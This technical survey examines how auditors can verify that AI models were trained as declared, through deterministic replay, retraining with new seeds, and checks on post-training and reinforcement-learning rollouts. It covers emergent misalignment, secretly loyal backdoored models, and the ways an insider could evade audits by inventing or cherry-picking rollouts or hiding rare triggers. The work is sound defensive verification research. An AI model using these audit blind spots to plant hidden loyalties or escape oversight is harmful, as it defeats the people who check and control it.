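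Adding in a fixed order was slower, however. FlashAttention-3, a popular program for computing attention, has a deterministic mode in which processors wait their turn to add. Qiang and colleagues found that this mode reduced the speed of the backward pass by up to 37.9%.

They showed that much of the waiting was avoidable. Suppose a text has four blocks of tokens, and each of four processors handles one block's contributions to itself and to later blocks. Processor 1 works on all four blocks, while processor 4 works only on block 4. All four processors add to block 4's gradient, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. FlashAttention-3 starts with the earliest block, so processor 1 reaches block 4 last, and processor 4 waits until then. If every processor starts with block 4 instead, processor 4 can add its part early and move on to other work.

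Let n be the number of processors, m the number of attention calculations in the layer, c the time to compute one block, and r the time to add its result. Leaving out a short start-up delay, the estimated times are

FlashAttention-3's order: m × n × (c + r)

reversed order: m × (n + 1) × (c + r) / 2.

With many processors, the reversed order should take about half as long. Real GPUs gained much less, because that estimate leaves out the time processors take to signal each other and the limits of their fastest memory. The best of the team's schedules made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. Even if that gain applied to the worst case, the pass would still run about 20% slower than with atomic additions (0.621 × 1.28 ≈ 0.79). Because attention is only part of a training step, the new schedules saved less on a complete layer, about 5% on average including the forward pass.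 This matched ByteDance's experience on thousands of GPUs.

Other teams have reduced the cost further. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Chinese company Meituan, describes training that was deterministic throughout, with an attention backward pass that ran at 95% of the ordinary speed. Achanta (2026), in *FoldAttention*, removed the need for a fixed order by having each processor round its contribution g<sub>i</sub> to a whole number before adding it:

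gradient = (1/α) × Σ round(α × g<sub>i</sub>).

Before the additions start, the program sets the scale α to a power of two, using an upper limit on the size of the sum so that the total always fits in a 32-bit whole number. As in Open-1B's 8-bit multiplications, the order of the additions then doesn't affect the result. On an H100, this method was 5% faster than the fastest non-deterministic program. It may not give identical bits on another type of GPU, which could compute a slightly different g<sub>i</sub> that rounds to another whole number.

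These results make DeepSeek's claim of a small overhead believable, at least for attention. They do not show that the overhead stays small in a complete run, which also involves communication between thousands of GPUs.

### A trillion-weight run at Microsoft

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives a fuller account of determinism in a complete pretraining run. The base model, MAI-Base-1, has about a trillion weights and was trained on 30 trillion tokens with about 8,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. Microsoft reports that two runs with the same hardware layout, settings and software version produce bitwise identical models.

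This required changes well beyond the GPU programs. The loading software delivers batches in the same order after every restart. Each checkpoint holds the complete training state, including the recent scaling factors for 8-bit numbers. When two experts score equally for a token, a fixed rule breaks the tie. Microsoft also turned off a feature that lets network switches add gradients in transit, because it could change the order of additions. It accepted slower communication in exchange.

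Microsoft does not say how much determinism slowed training overall either, but it reports that deterministic attention was a bottleneck in earlier versions of the model, and that newer deterministic programs later made training 1.14 times as fast. In the final run, the GPUs sustained about 20% of their theoretical maximum speed, compared with about 5% for Open-1B. The models and GPUs differ too much for this comparison to measure how much cross-hardware reproducibility slows training, but it shows that determinism without cross-hardware reproducibility permits much faster training.

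Microsoft's engineers also routinely re-execute some steps. When hardware fails, the run restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then, and the engineers check that the losses match those from the first attempt. These repeats took 6.5 hours in the final run, or a little over 1% of its length. An auditor could also compare hashes of the weights with very little extra computation. But this would cover only the steps repeated after a failure, and the repeats run on machines that the trainer controls.

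### What an auditor could replay

| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MAI-Base-1 | Open-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.6 trillion | About 1 trillion | 1.6 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 33 trillion | 30 trillion | 400 billion |
| Conditions for identical bits | Not specified | Same hardware layout, settings and software | Can differ in hardware |
| Stated cost | "Minimal", no figure | Some loss of efficiency, no total | About 5 to 7 times slower |
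| Material for outside replay | None | None | Data, code, checkpoints and hashes |

DeepSeek does not promise identical bits on other hardware or on a cluster with a different layout. Its attention method makes identical bits unlikely on another type of GPU, because a GPU with more processors would use more buffers and divide the sum differently. DeepSeek tested one of its communication methods on NVIDIA and Huawei chips, but reports only that it was faster on both. An auditor with fewer GPUs of the original type could in principle compute each original GPU's share of the work in turn, as Open-1B's replay program does. Neither DeepSeek nor Microsoft describes a program for this.

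A replay of DeepSeek-V4 would also have to reproduce its stochastic rounding. To halve the amount of data the GPUs exchange, DeepSeek shortens the gradients of the experts to 16 bits and rounds them up or down at random. A value three-tenths of the way from one 16-bit number to the next rounds up 30% of the time, so the errors tend to average out. A replay can reproduce this rounding only if the random numbers come from a seeded generator whose state is in the checkpoint. DeepSeek does not mention a seed. Its claim of determinism suggests there is one, but an auditor would have to confirm this, and should include it among the seeds that the trainer cannot choose.

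When DeepSeek's software detects a jump in the loss, it goes back a short way and resumes training, temporarily using weights from several steps earlier to decide which experts receive each token. A replay that starts during such a period needs those earlier weights, or the decisions made with them, as well as the current state. The transcript should also record every return to an earlier step.

Outsiders cannot attempt any of this, because DeepSeek has released the models' weights but not the training data, the training logs, or the intermediate checkpoints with their optimizer states. It describes the data only in general terms. A second team inside DeepSeek could have access to all of these records if the company kept them. A company auditing its own staff would already have much of the difficult engineering in place.

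### How much of a burden is it?

Researchers disagree about whether regulators could expect determinism from developers in general. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes that rival states check compliance with an AI agreement by replaying random samples of the work done in each other's data centres. Developers would avoid atomic additions whose order can vary, and would record whatever affects rounding, including GPU type, software versions, and how they divided the work.

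In the discussion of *A System Overview* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter called exact replay "a stack-wide re-engineering nightmare" because it requires every part of the system to be deterministic, including the framework, the network software, the data loading and every custom GPU program. Some operations have no deterministic version, and developers cannot change closed code from their suppliers. Any update could silently stop the replay from matching the original run. The commenter expected most work to slow down so much that developers would move it to unmonitored computers.

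The paper's author replied that running a model under fixed conditions usually already gives identical results. In the author's tests, only atomic additions had caused true nondeterminism, and the author took DeepSeek's report as a sign that developers have an incentive to remove it. The commenter conceded the point for running finished models but not for training, where determinism isn't the default and each step depends on the previous ones.

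Microsoft's experience supports part of each argument. Its engineers did have to control every layer the commenter listed, and few developers could match that effort. But the engineers found a workable way to handle updates. After each change, they train small reference models and check whether the results exactly match earlier ones. They accept some rounding changes and keep a history of them. An auditor of an old run can avoid updates by using archived software.

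The commenter also claimed that the dependence between steps rules out cheap random checks, but spot-checks avoid this problem by starting from saved checkpoints.

Published overheads vary widely when reinforcement learning is included. *Native Interaction Models* (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines made generation and training match for less than 5% extra time overall. With vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026), a similar match took 25% more time on one machine with eight GPUs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) put the overhead of deterministic generation alone at 34%. The trend is encouraging, but none of these figures covers the private software of companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

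The two sides are partly discussing different demands. Requiring determinism for every job in every data centre could well be prohibitive, but requiring it only for the few runs that produce a company's main models looks like a modest burden for a developer with strong engineers, since DeepSeek, Microsoft and Meituan all chose it without outside pressure.

The commenter also worried that frequent false alarms would lead auditors to ignore mismatches. Determinism removes the most common innocent cause, but a faulty chip can still silently corrupt a calculation. The auditor can repeat the step on several machines. If they agree with one another but not with the trainer, the original result was wrong, although the auditor still can't tell whether a chip or a person caused the error. In either case, the company can remove the altered weights by restarting training from the last checkpoint that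 matched. Restarting wastes much less computation if the auditor replays steps during the run instead of after it.

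## Retraining with different random seeds

Exact replay is sometimes impossible because the trainer kept no intermediate checkpoints, the original GPUs are unavailable, or the software added numbers in an order that nobody recorded. An auditor can still train a new model from the declared data, code and settings and compare its behaviour, though not its weights, with the original's.

Reusing the trainer's seed hardly helps once the re-run stops matching the original bit for bit. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, took a language model with a billion weights and pretrained it twice more on their own GPUs, with the same starting weights and data order. They gave all the models the same safety training and measured how often each one refused 3,212 harmful prompts. The refusal rates had a correlation of 0.844 between models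 that shared a seed and 0.814 between models with different seeds, where 1 is perfect agreement.

An even smaller change can have the same effect. *MultiSTEVE-1s* is a collection of 140 fine-tuned versions of an agent that plays Minecraft. Some training runs differed only in the last bit of one starting weight, yet the agents behaved nearly as differently from one another as agents trained with entirely different random choices. An auditor who cannot reproduce a run bit for bit may as well use new seeds, which also stops the trainer from choosing a convenient one.

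### Underspecification

New seeds change a model's behaviour because the training data leaves much of it open. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new examples of the same kind as the training data. If R(f) is the average loss of model f on such examples, and R<sub>min</sub> is the lowest loss the procedure can reach, these models form the set

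{ f : R(f) ≤ R<sub>min</sub> + ε }

for some small ε. The equation x + y = 10 has many solutions in the same way, and nothing in it favours x = 3 over x = 8. Training moves a model into the set, but chance largely decides where in the set it ends up.

D'Amour and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 fifty times, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Pairs of classifiers disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and on 51% of a set that showed objects in more varied settings.

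Underspecification, where the training data leaves a trait open, differs from a defect that the data itself causes. One skin cancer classifier, for example, relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so any model that learned well from it would use them. A trait that the declared data strongly favours should therefore reappear in every retrained model, while a trait that the data leaves open may appear in only some of them.

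### Training the same language model many times

For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They changed only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. They then tested the models on pairs such as "the cook thanked the waiter" and "the waiter thanked the cook", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

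For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the pretraining as well, 25 times. One test measured gender bias in how the models matched pronouns to occupations. The bias score averaged 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.11 between pretraining seeds. They would have expected a standard deviation of 0.05 if the pretraining seed made no difference.

Sellam and colleagues also compared their models with the original BERT, as an auditor would, and the original looked like an outlier. Models trained for the declared million steps matched it on a question-answering test but did worse on a set of language-understanding tasks. Models trained for two million steps matched it on those tasks but beat it at question answering, by 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points on one version of the test. These differences probably arose because the exact training data was no longer available,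 so they used a newer version, and because they had simplified one of the settings. Retraining without the exact original data and settings can therefore produce the same kind of mismatch as tampering.

For models that generate text, the most systematic study is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). It covers five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten pretraining runs at each size. Every run used the same 300 billion tokens but had different starting weights and batches. Average accuracy was generally consistent between runs of the same size, but the models often gave different answers to the same question. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa:

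κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

On two sets of science questions, κ settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of four-option questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they gave the same answer to about 62% of them.

Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their model size. Both were among the ten runs of the largest model, and in both the loss had jumped during training. An auditor who retrained the model only once and got one of these runs would have seen a mismatch even if the trainer had been honest.

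### Refusal and misalignment

Chang and colleagues provide the best evidence on a safety-relevant trait, how often a model refuses prompts. They started with 75 models from *DataDecide* (2025), a public collection that includes three pretraining runs with different seeds for each of 25 datasets. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, and compared refusal rates prompt by prompt.

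| Models compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| Same pretraining data, different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Different pretraining data | 0.779 |

Retraining on the same data changed which prompts a model refused almost as much as switching to different data did. An auditor who compared individual refusals would therefore learn little about whether the trainer had declared the right pretraining data. Overall refusal rates are more informative. The dataset accounted for about 49% of the variance in refusal rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%, although all three figures are very uncertain.

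Some effects of fine-tuning go in the same direction with every seed but vary in size. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning always made models more harmful, but the harmfulness score of one small Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that training a model's response style made its answers more stereotyped with all three seeds, by 0.57 to 1.24 percentage points. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), political preferences followed the same overall pattern across three seeds, but the spread between seeds was about six times as large for some combinations of model and training method as for others.

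Other effects appear with only some seeds. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models and found emergent misalignment consistently across seeds in only two. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested ways of stopping misalignment from spreading during reinforcement learning, and all but one failed with at least one seed. In *Why2Speak* (2026), another study of reinforcement learning, one measure of behaviour was positive in two runs and negative in the third.

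However, fine-tuning data may determine some broad traits fairly firmly, which would make those traits good candidates for an audit. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task to look for a model that learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned in general, and they found no strong example.

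### Why 19 retrained models

Suppose that an auditor retrains k models and scores them and the original on one trait, such as how often they give harmful advice. If the trainer was honest, the original is simply one more draw from the same recipe. Leaving ties aside, each of the k + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the original does is

P = 1 / (k + 1).

By convention, a result counts as evidence if it would occur by chance at most 5% of the time. This requires at least 19 retrained models (k + 1 ≥ 20). With three retrained models, an original trained as declared would have the highest score a quarter of the time.

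Nineteen retrained models are enough only if the auditor chooses the trait and the direction in advance. If an unusually low score would also count as suspicious, the chance of a false alarm doubles to 2 / (k + 1), and the auditor needs 39 models. Testing several traits also raises the chance of a false alarm. Auditors have good reason to test several, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and found that models with similar overall scores could misbehave in very different ways. But if the eight traits varied independently, an honest original compared with 19 retrained models would have the highest score on at least one trait 1 − 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or 34%, of the time. Keeping the overall rate of false alarms to 5% by the simplest correction would take 159 retrained models.

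Asking each model more questions does not reduce the number of models needed. It makes each model's score more precise, but the auditor also has to know how much scores vary between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that this variance was about twice the variance from sampling test questions. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) treats each training run as a single observation. With four runs of one kind and five of another, there are 126 ways to divide the nine scores between the groups, so the smallest p-value a permutation test can give is 1/126, or 0.8%. An auditor comparing one original with k retrained models has only k + 1 ways to divide the scores, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/(k + 1).

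Fewer models are enough if the auditor assumes that scores follow a bell curve. The original then has to exceed the average of the retrained models by

t × s × √(1 + 1/k),

where s is the standard deviation of their scores and t comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in s.

| Retrained models | Chance that an honest original scores highest | Gap needed under the bell-curve assumption |
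|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 7.7 standard deviations |
| 3 | 25% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 17% | 2.3 |
| 9 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 19 | 5% | 1.8 |

In Chang and colleagues' experiment, a single model's overall rate of failing to refuse typically differed from its dataset's average by 3.4 percentage points. With that spread, an auditor with three retrained models would notice an original that was 12 points worse than average, but not one that was 8 points worse. The assumption that results follow a bell curve is also doubtful for a trait that only some seeds produce.

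Even a comparison with 19 retrained models would often miss a modest change. If tampering had raised the original model's expected score by one standard deviation, and scores followed a bell curve, the original would outscore all 19 only about 23% of the time. With a rise of two standard deviations, it would do so 56% of the time.

Few people have enough computing power to do this for a large model. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) describes pretraining ten models with 7 billion weights each. According to Chang and colleagues, each run took about 15,000 GPU-hours, so 19 runs would take about 285,000. Researchers who study emergent misalignment usually train far fewer models, and *Open problems in emergent misalignment* recommends at least a couple for every setup.

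Exact replay can take less GPU time than retraining with many different seeds, and it provides much stronger evidence. Open-1B trained 6.7 times more slowly than it would have in ordinary software, so training it reproducibly and then replaying the whole run would take about 13 times the GPU time of one ordinary run. An ordinary run followed by 19 retrainings would take 20 times the GPU time of one ordinary run. Deterministic training on matching hardware would take far less GPU time than either.

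### Smaller copies as stand-ins

An auditor could save most of this cost by retraining smaller models on the same data, and some findings carry over between sizes. Chang and colleagues saw the same pattern in models with 150 million and 300 million weights as in models with a billion. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the training history of their 31-million-weight models, then applied it to their 410-million-weight models. It distinguished the two abnormal runs from the eight normal ones, but needed most of the training history to do so.

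A small model may lack a trait that a large model learns from the same data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) shows that the seed can split models of the same size into two groups, one that learns a skill well and one that learns it poorly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes the same split and reports that larger models succeed more often. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were also more prone to emergent misalignment. If the original model misbehaves and smaller retrained copies do not, the difference in size may be the only reason.

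The auditor could instead use small copies to estimate the spread between seeds, then use that estimate to judge the gap between the original and a single full-size retrained model. If the spread is σ, the difference between two honest models has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so under the bell-curve assumption the original would have to exceed the retrained model by 1.645 × √2 × σ, or about 2.3σ.

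Using small copies to estimate how much a large model varies between runs works only if both vary equally, which they may not. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. If an auditor used the smaller model's σ to set a 5% false alarm rate, the actual rate for the larger model would be about 28%. Small copies are therefore better suited to deciding which traits are stable enough to test than to judging the original.

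### Broad changes and hidden triggers

Behavioural comparison works best when tampering changes how a model behaves in general. For example, if an insider secretly added insecure code to the fine-tuning data, the original model might give misaligned answers to many ordinary questions, while a model retrained on the declared data would not. The auditor could detect this difference without knowing what the insider had added, provided that it was large compared with the usual variation between seeds.

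A backdoor is harder to find this way, because its trigger has to be among the test prompts. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, 10,000 random prompts have about a 1% chance of including it. Training more models for comparison does not improve this chance, because they all answer the same prompts. Lamerton and Roger's models, which were secretly loyal to a politician, hardly differed from normal ones in ordinary conversations, so comparing them with 19 clean models on such conversations would have revealed very little.

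An auditor might instead look for individual prompts on which the original model gives an unusual answer, but honestly trained models also differ from one another on many prompts. With 19 retrained models and 10,000 prompts, an honestly trained original would have the highest score on about 500 prompts by chance. The auditor could focus on the largest differences, such as a response that the original always gives and the retrained models never do, but the trigger would still have to be among the prompts tested.

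### When retraining is worth doing

Retraining does not rely on the trainer's log, so lost or falsified checkpoints cannot affect the result as long as the auditor has the declared data, code and settings. Because the weights do not have to match, the auditor can also use independent training software, which avoids any malicious code hidden in the trainer's. However, small, innocent differences between the programs might change the model's behaviour.

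The method is most useful once somebody has found a suspicious trait. Suppose users notice that a model recommends one company's products whenever they ask about a certain kind of purchase, and the trainer blames the web pages in the training data. If the retrained models do the same, the cause is probably in the declared data or code. If none of them do, either the original acquired the trait by chance or something undeclared caused it. Let p be the probability that an honest run produces the trait. The chance that the original has it and k retrained models all lack it is then

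p × (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

If training as declared produces a trait with probability p, the chance that the original model shows it and none of k retrained models do is p(1 − p)^k. This is largest when p = 1/(k + 1), so it can never exceed 25% with one retrained model, 10.5% with three or 1.9% with 19. Three retrained models without the trait are therefore fairly strong evidence that the original was not trained as declared, even if the auditor does not know p. The calculation assumes that the auditor picked the trait before comparing the models. It would be misleading if the auditor had searched thousands of behaviours for one that only the original showed.

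The evidence is also weaker when the trait is a matter of degree. In one set of MultiSTEVE-1s agents, all similarly good at their trained tasks, one killed villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50% of the time. Their training runs differed only in random choices, so even a tenfold difference can arise by chance. A specific and elaborate behaviour, such as promoting a named politician only to people with certain views, is much less likely to arise by chance.

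A company that remains unsure can release a retrained model instead of the original. The retrained model won't have any backdoor that came only from undeclared data or edited weights, even if nobody finds the backdoor's trigger.

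## Re-running only the post-training

An auditor who lacks the resources to repeat a whole training run could leave out pretraining. The trainer publishes a hash of the base checkpoint, the model as it stands after pretraining, and the auditor starts from that checkpoint and repeats only the post-training. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then shows it pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the auditor's final weights match the delivered weights bit for bit, the declared post-training is enough to turn the base checkpoint into the delivered model.

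Every record of the run has to refer to the hashed base model. When Xia and colleagues tested records that left out the base model's identity, a trainer could swap in a different base model undetected.

Post-training is a sensible place to concentrate an audit because it most directly determines what a model refuses, whom it helps and what it tries to achieve. That makes it an obvious place to plant a secret loyalty, and Lamerton and Roger created theirs by fine-tuning. Post-training datasets are also far smaller than pretraining datasets. DeepSeek used about 85,000 prompts to train an earlier model for agentic tasks, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). An AI monitor could easily read all of them, whereas the pretraining data of even a 13-billion-weight model can contain 150 million documents.

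### Post-training's share of the computation

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models used to take about 100 times as much computation to pretrain as to post-train. Post-training's share began to grow around September 2024, when researchers found ways to use much more reinforcement learning to teach models to reason.

Post-training still takes a small share of the compute for some recent models. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model whose post-training took about 4,000 of 250,000 GPU-hours, or 1.6%. At the report's price of €2 per GPU-hour, repeating the post-training would cost €8,000, compared with €500,000 for the whole run. But DeepSeek-V3.2's post-training used more than 10% as much compute as its pretraining.

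The share can be much higher when a company builds on another company's base model. Cursor, the maker of a programming tool, started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of the resulting model's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. Some of that 85% may have been continued pretraining, which Cursor used for the previous version.

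Post-training's share of the training budget may keep growing. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, for a model with 20 million weights, the best share to put into reinforcement learning rather than pretraining rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. It is unclear how well this carries over to models thousands of times larger.

Post-training takes a larger share of training's GPU time than of its arithmetic, because generating text leaves much of a GPU idle. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that GPUs run at 5% to 20% of their maximum speed during reinforcement learning and at 15% to 35% during pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. EngGPT2's post-training took 1.6% of the GPU-hours but about 0.6% of the arithmetic.

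Repeating all of the post-training is practical for a small model. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a search agent with 9 billion weights that needed about 240 GPU-hours of fine-tuning and 1,536 of reinforcement learning. A large model needs far more computation. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) reports that one step of reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V3.2 took 50 minutes on 512 AI processors. At that speed, a thousand steps would take about five weeks. DeepSeek's own run took thousands of steps, presumably on a faster system.

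### Fine-tuning and preference training

Fine-tuning replays like pretraining, because the examples are in a file before training starts. Xia and colleagues worked with LoRA, an economical kind of fine-tuning that leaves the base weights W<sub>0</sub> unchanged and learns a small correction to them:

W = W<sub>0</sub> + (α/r) × B × A.

Here α is a constant, and A and B are long, thin matrices whose shorter side is r. If W<sub>0</sub> has 4,096 rows and columns and r is 8, the correction has 65,536 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W<sub>0</sub>. Checkpoints are therefore small enough to save often.

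On a 7-billion-weight model, recording a replayable run took 13% longer than ordinary training with texts of 512 tokens and 50% longer with texts of 2,048 tokens. Almost all of the extra time came from deterministic arithmetic, and hashing and saving the records added less than 1%. The resulting models' accuracy in predicting unseen text was within 0.011 percentage points of that of normally trained models.

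Xia and colleagues also used the trainer's logs to choose which steps to replay, looking for unusual changes in the loss or the weights. This worked for only some kinds of cheating. In runs of 200 steps, the most unusual 15% of steps included 9 of the 15 steps where the trainer had used the wrong learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 where the trainer had skipped the update. An auditor can avoid this problem by replaying every step, which is realistic for a run this short.

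Preference training can be re-run in the same way once the pairs of answers are in a file. The usual method compares the current model with a frozen earlier copy, so the transcript has to identify that copy too.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning produces its own training data as it goes. For each prompt, the model generates several rollouts, and the grader gives each one a reward. DeepSeek-V3.2's method then calculates an advantage for each rollout:

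advantage = reward − average reward for the same prompt.

If four attempts at a maths problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75, and the others each have −0.25. The update makes the tokens in the correct attempt more likely and those in the others less likely. The next rollouts come from the updated model, so a single different token early in the run can change all the data that follows.

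Rollouts also increasingly involve tools. In LMSYS's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a post-training system, the model can act over many turns in an isolated environment. A web page or program that the model used may behave differently when the auditor tries it again. Cursor uses real users' reactions as rewards and releases improved versions several times a day, and an auditor cannot recreate those reactions.

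The grader is often a model too. DeepSeek-V3.2's training used a model to grade general tasks, with a separate list of criteria for each prompt. In *Thomson* (2026), 32 additional GPUs ran throughout each stage of reinforcement learning just for grading.

The auditor also has to know which version of the model produced each rollout. The simplest arrangement is to generate a batch of rollouts and update the weights before generating more, but vLLM's developers note that large runs seldom work this way. DeepSeek-V3.2's training run generated a large batch and used it for several updates, so the later updates trained on rollouts from an out-of-date version of the model.

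*DeepSeek-V4* describes another stage that needs extra records. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then trained the final model to imitate them on text that the final model had generated. Replaying this stage requires the weights of every specialist, and a complete audit would also have to repeat their training.

### Checking updates and rollouts separately

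An auditor can divide the problem into two parts. One is to replay the updates, treating the logged rollouts and rewards as declared data, like a fine-tuning dataset. The other is to take a random sample of the rollouts and test whether the declared model produced them.

Replaying the updates avoids the tools, the graders and slow text generation, but it requires a detailed log. The update formula uses the probability the model gave each token when generating it, so the log must include those probabilities. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the log would also have to include which experts processed each token and which tokens the sampler could choose from. DeepSeek reuses both in training because training is less stable without them.

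This part of the check exposes undeclared updates and edited weights, but not invented rollouts. An insider could write a conversation in which the model favours a certain politician, log it as a rollout with a high reward, and train on it, and the replay would still match perfectly. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a small study of reinforcement learning that linked every action and weight update in a chain of hashes, notes that passing its checks does not prove the log's keeper was honest.

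Testing the rollouts is possible because the random choices in text generation can come from a seed. In SGLang, a program for running language models, the deterministic mode chooses the token i with the highest value of

z<sub>i</sub> + G<sub>i</sub>,

where z<sub>i</sub> is the model's score for that token, adjusted for how much variety the trainer wants, and G<sub>i</sub> is a random number that the program derives from the seed. The G<sub>i</sub> follow a distribution (called the Gumbel distribution) that makes each token win exactly as often as its probability implies. The same text and seed therefore give the same next token every time, as LMSYS explains.

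If the rollout used tools, the auditor supplies the recorded results at the points where the model originally received them. DeepSeek-V4's infrastructure already keeps suitable records to recover from interruptions. It saves each token as soon as the model generates it, and logs every command the model runs in its test environment, along with the result.

The auditor can give the model the whole logged rollout at once, which is quicker than generating the text again one token at a time. The auditor then adds the random numbers to the model's scores at every position and checks that the logged token comes out highest. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) puts the efficiency gain from processing known text in parallel at 10 to 100 times. Replaying an update already requires running each rollout through the model, so if generation and training match bit for bit, and the rollouts came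 from the current weights, the auditor could in principle check all of them with very little extra computation.

Otherwise, a random sample still gives reasonable protection. If an insider has invented 250 rollouts and the auditor checks 1% of the total, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99<sup>250</sup> ≈ 92%,

however long the run is. Putting all 250 into one training step does not help the insider, because the auditor draws individual rollouts. If only ten are false, however, the chance falls to about 10%.

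The auditor should also recompute the sampled rollouts' rewards, since an insider could log a false reward for a genuine rollout. This is easy when a program checks the answer, but users' reactions can't be recomputed, so they have to remain declared data.

An insider could also cheat by generating a thousand genuine rollouts and keeping the few that favour the politician. *DeepSeek-V4* describes how a similar bias can arise by accident. If the system restarts interrupted rollouts from scratch, short answers are more likely to survive, and the model learns to write shorter ones. The auditor should therefore fix the seed for each rollout in advance and require the trainer to log discarded rollouts too.

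### Making a model repeat itself

These tests require the model to give exactly the same scores for the same text, which most systems for running language models do not guarantee. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces this mainly to batching. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the number of requests affects how its GPU programs split up their sums, and therefore how each result is rounded. A program is batch-invariant if its result for each text is the same whatever else is in the batch.

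To measure the problem, Thinking Machines Lab gave a 235-billion-weight model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with settings that always choose the most likely token. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 and "New York City" in 8. With batch-invariant programs, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

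The remedy is to split each sum the same way every time. For attention, this means fixing the size of the pieces instead of their number. A program that divides 1,000 earlier tokens among four processors would normally give each 250, but it would divide them differently if a different number of processors were available. The batch-invariant version always uses pieces of 256 tokens and a remainder, so the order of the additions stays the same.

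LMSYS built on this work to make reinforcement learning repeatable. It combined SGLang with slime, a reinforcement learning system, and trained an 8-billion-weight model twice. The two runs produced identical curves, though comparing hashes of the final weights would be a stricter test. The *Reproducibility* page of slime's documentation lists the few settings required.

*Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* (Hu, Huang and colleagues) describes a similar feature of verl, another reinforcement learning system. The feature needs fixed rules for which request the system handles first and which copy of the model handles it. The grading model's software does not support batch invariance, so the model has to process one rollout at a time, which slows training severely.

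| Source | What was slower | Cost of exact repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Generating text | 62% more time, or 112% before improvements to attention |
| LMSYS | Generating text | 34% more time on average |
| Gond and colleagues, testing SGLang | Generating text for 11 requests at once | Speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second |
| vLLM | Reinforcement learning, with generation and training matched | 2.4 times as long |
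| Hu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning without a grading model | Speed typically fell by 10% to 30% |

In Gond and colleagues' test, only one of the 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, but all of them slowed down. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text at full speed with ordinary programs. A verifier then recomputes the latest tokens in batches of a fixed size, so that the rounding is always the same. If a token differs, the system discards it and everything after it and continues from the last token that matched. More than half of the requests needed no correction. The main advantage is that only requests that need repeatable answers require the extra computation. An audited training run would gain less from this, because every rollout would need to be repeatable.

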